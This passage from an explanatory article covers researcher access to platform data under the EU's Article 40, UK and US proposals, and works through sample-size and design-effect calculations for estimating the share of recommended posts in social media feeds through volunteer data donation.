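Neither country has a working equivalent of Article 40. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government powers to create a data access system for online safety researchers, but the government still has to settle its funding, governance and technical design. A task force report by Boutopoulou and others recommends an independent intermediary that would obtain data from platforms and give researchers access. The intermediary would take years to build, so the task force also recommends clearer rules for scraping and easier data donation in the meantime.

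Under the EU's procedure, each vetted researcher has to negotiate the definition of a recommended post separately with each company. An intermediary that collected data from every platform could insist on the same definition for all of them.

In the United States, senators have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but it is not yet law. American researchers can apply for data under Article 40 because applicants don't have to be based in the EU, though they have to study risks there. Lawsuits have produced more information about American users. The antitrust case against Meta revealed how much time Americans spend on friends' posts, and no DSA audit appears to have revealed the same for Europeans. However, lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the parties ask for the figures that help their case.

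### How large a sample would have to be

If companies don't provide comparable shares, researchers could ask volunteers to donate their data or record their feeds. The number of people they need depends on how precise the result has to be. For a share p with a margin of error e, at 95% confidence, the number of independent views is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If the recommended share is near 50%, researchers need about 2,400 views (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004) to estimate it to within two percentage points.

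But views from the same person aren't independent. Someone who follows only a few accounts will see mostly recommendations, so her second hundred views will look much like her first. Statisticians adjust for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of views per person, and ρ is the correlation between views from the same person. With 300 views each and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 90.7. The researchers would need about 218,000 views from 726 people. Collecting more from each person hardly helps:

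| Views per person | Total views needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,401 | 2,401 |
| 30 | 23,290 | 777 |
| 300 | 217,771 | 726 |
| 3,000 | 2,162,581 | 721 |

The researchers need at least about 720 people, however many views each person provides. The result is sensitive to the correlation, which nobody seems to have measured across platforms. If the correlation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, 248 people with 300 views each would be enough.

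Recruiting 726 people for one platform in one country is realistic, since Chen and colleagues recruited more for their browser extension. Separate figures for ten platforms in all 27 EU countries would require about 196,000 people if each took part for one platform. This could fall to about 65,000 if each volunteer used three of the platforms, but recruiting in small countries would still be difficult because Malta needs as many participants as Germany.

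Accepting a margin of error of five points would reduce the required sample from 196,000 people to about 32,000. EU-wide figures without a breakdown by country would require only 7,260 people for ten platforms. But small annual changes would be hard to detect even with the more precise design. The margin of error for the difference between two separate surveys is about 2.8 points, so a real rise from 50% to 52% could easily be mistaken for chance. An index like Sahoo's would need larger samples or the companies' own logs.

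A larger sample also can't correct for differences between volunteers and other users. If volunteers follow more accounts than average, an estimate based on 196,000 of them will be precise but wrong.

Companies can avoid sampling error because they already log every view. The Commission could set a single definition of a recommended view and require each platform to publish the share of views that meet it in each country every year. Auditors could choose a few countries at random and compare the published figures with data donated by users. If 726 people in a country donated data and they resembled the platform's other users there, auditors would almost certainly notice a figure that was five percentage points off.
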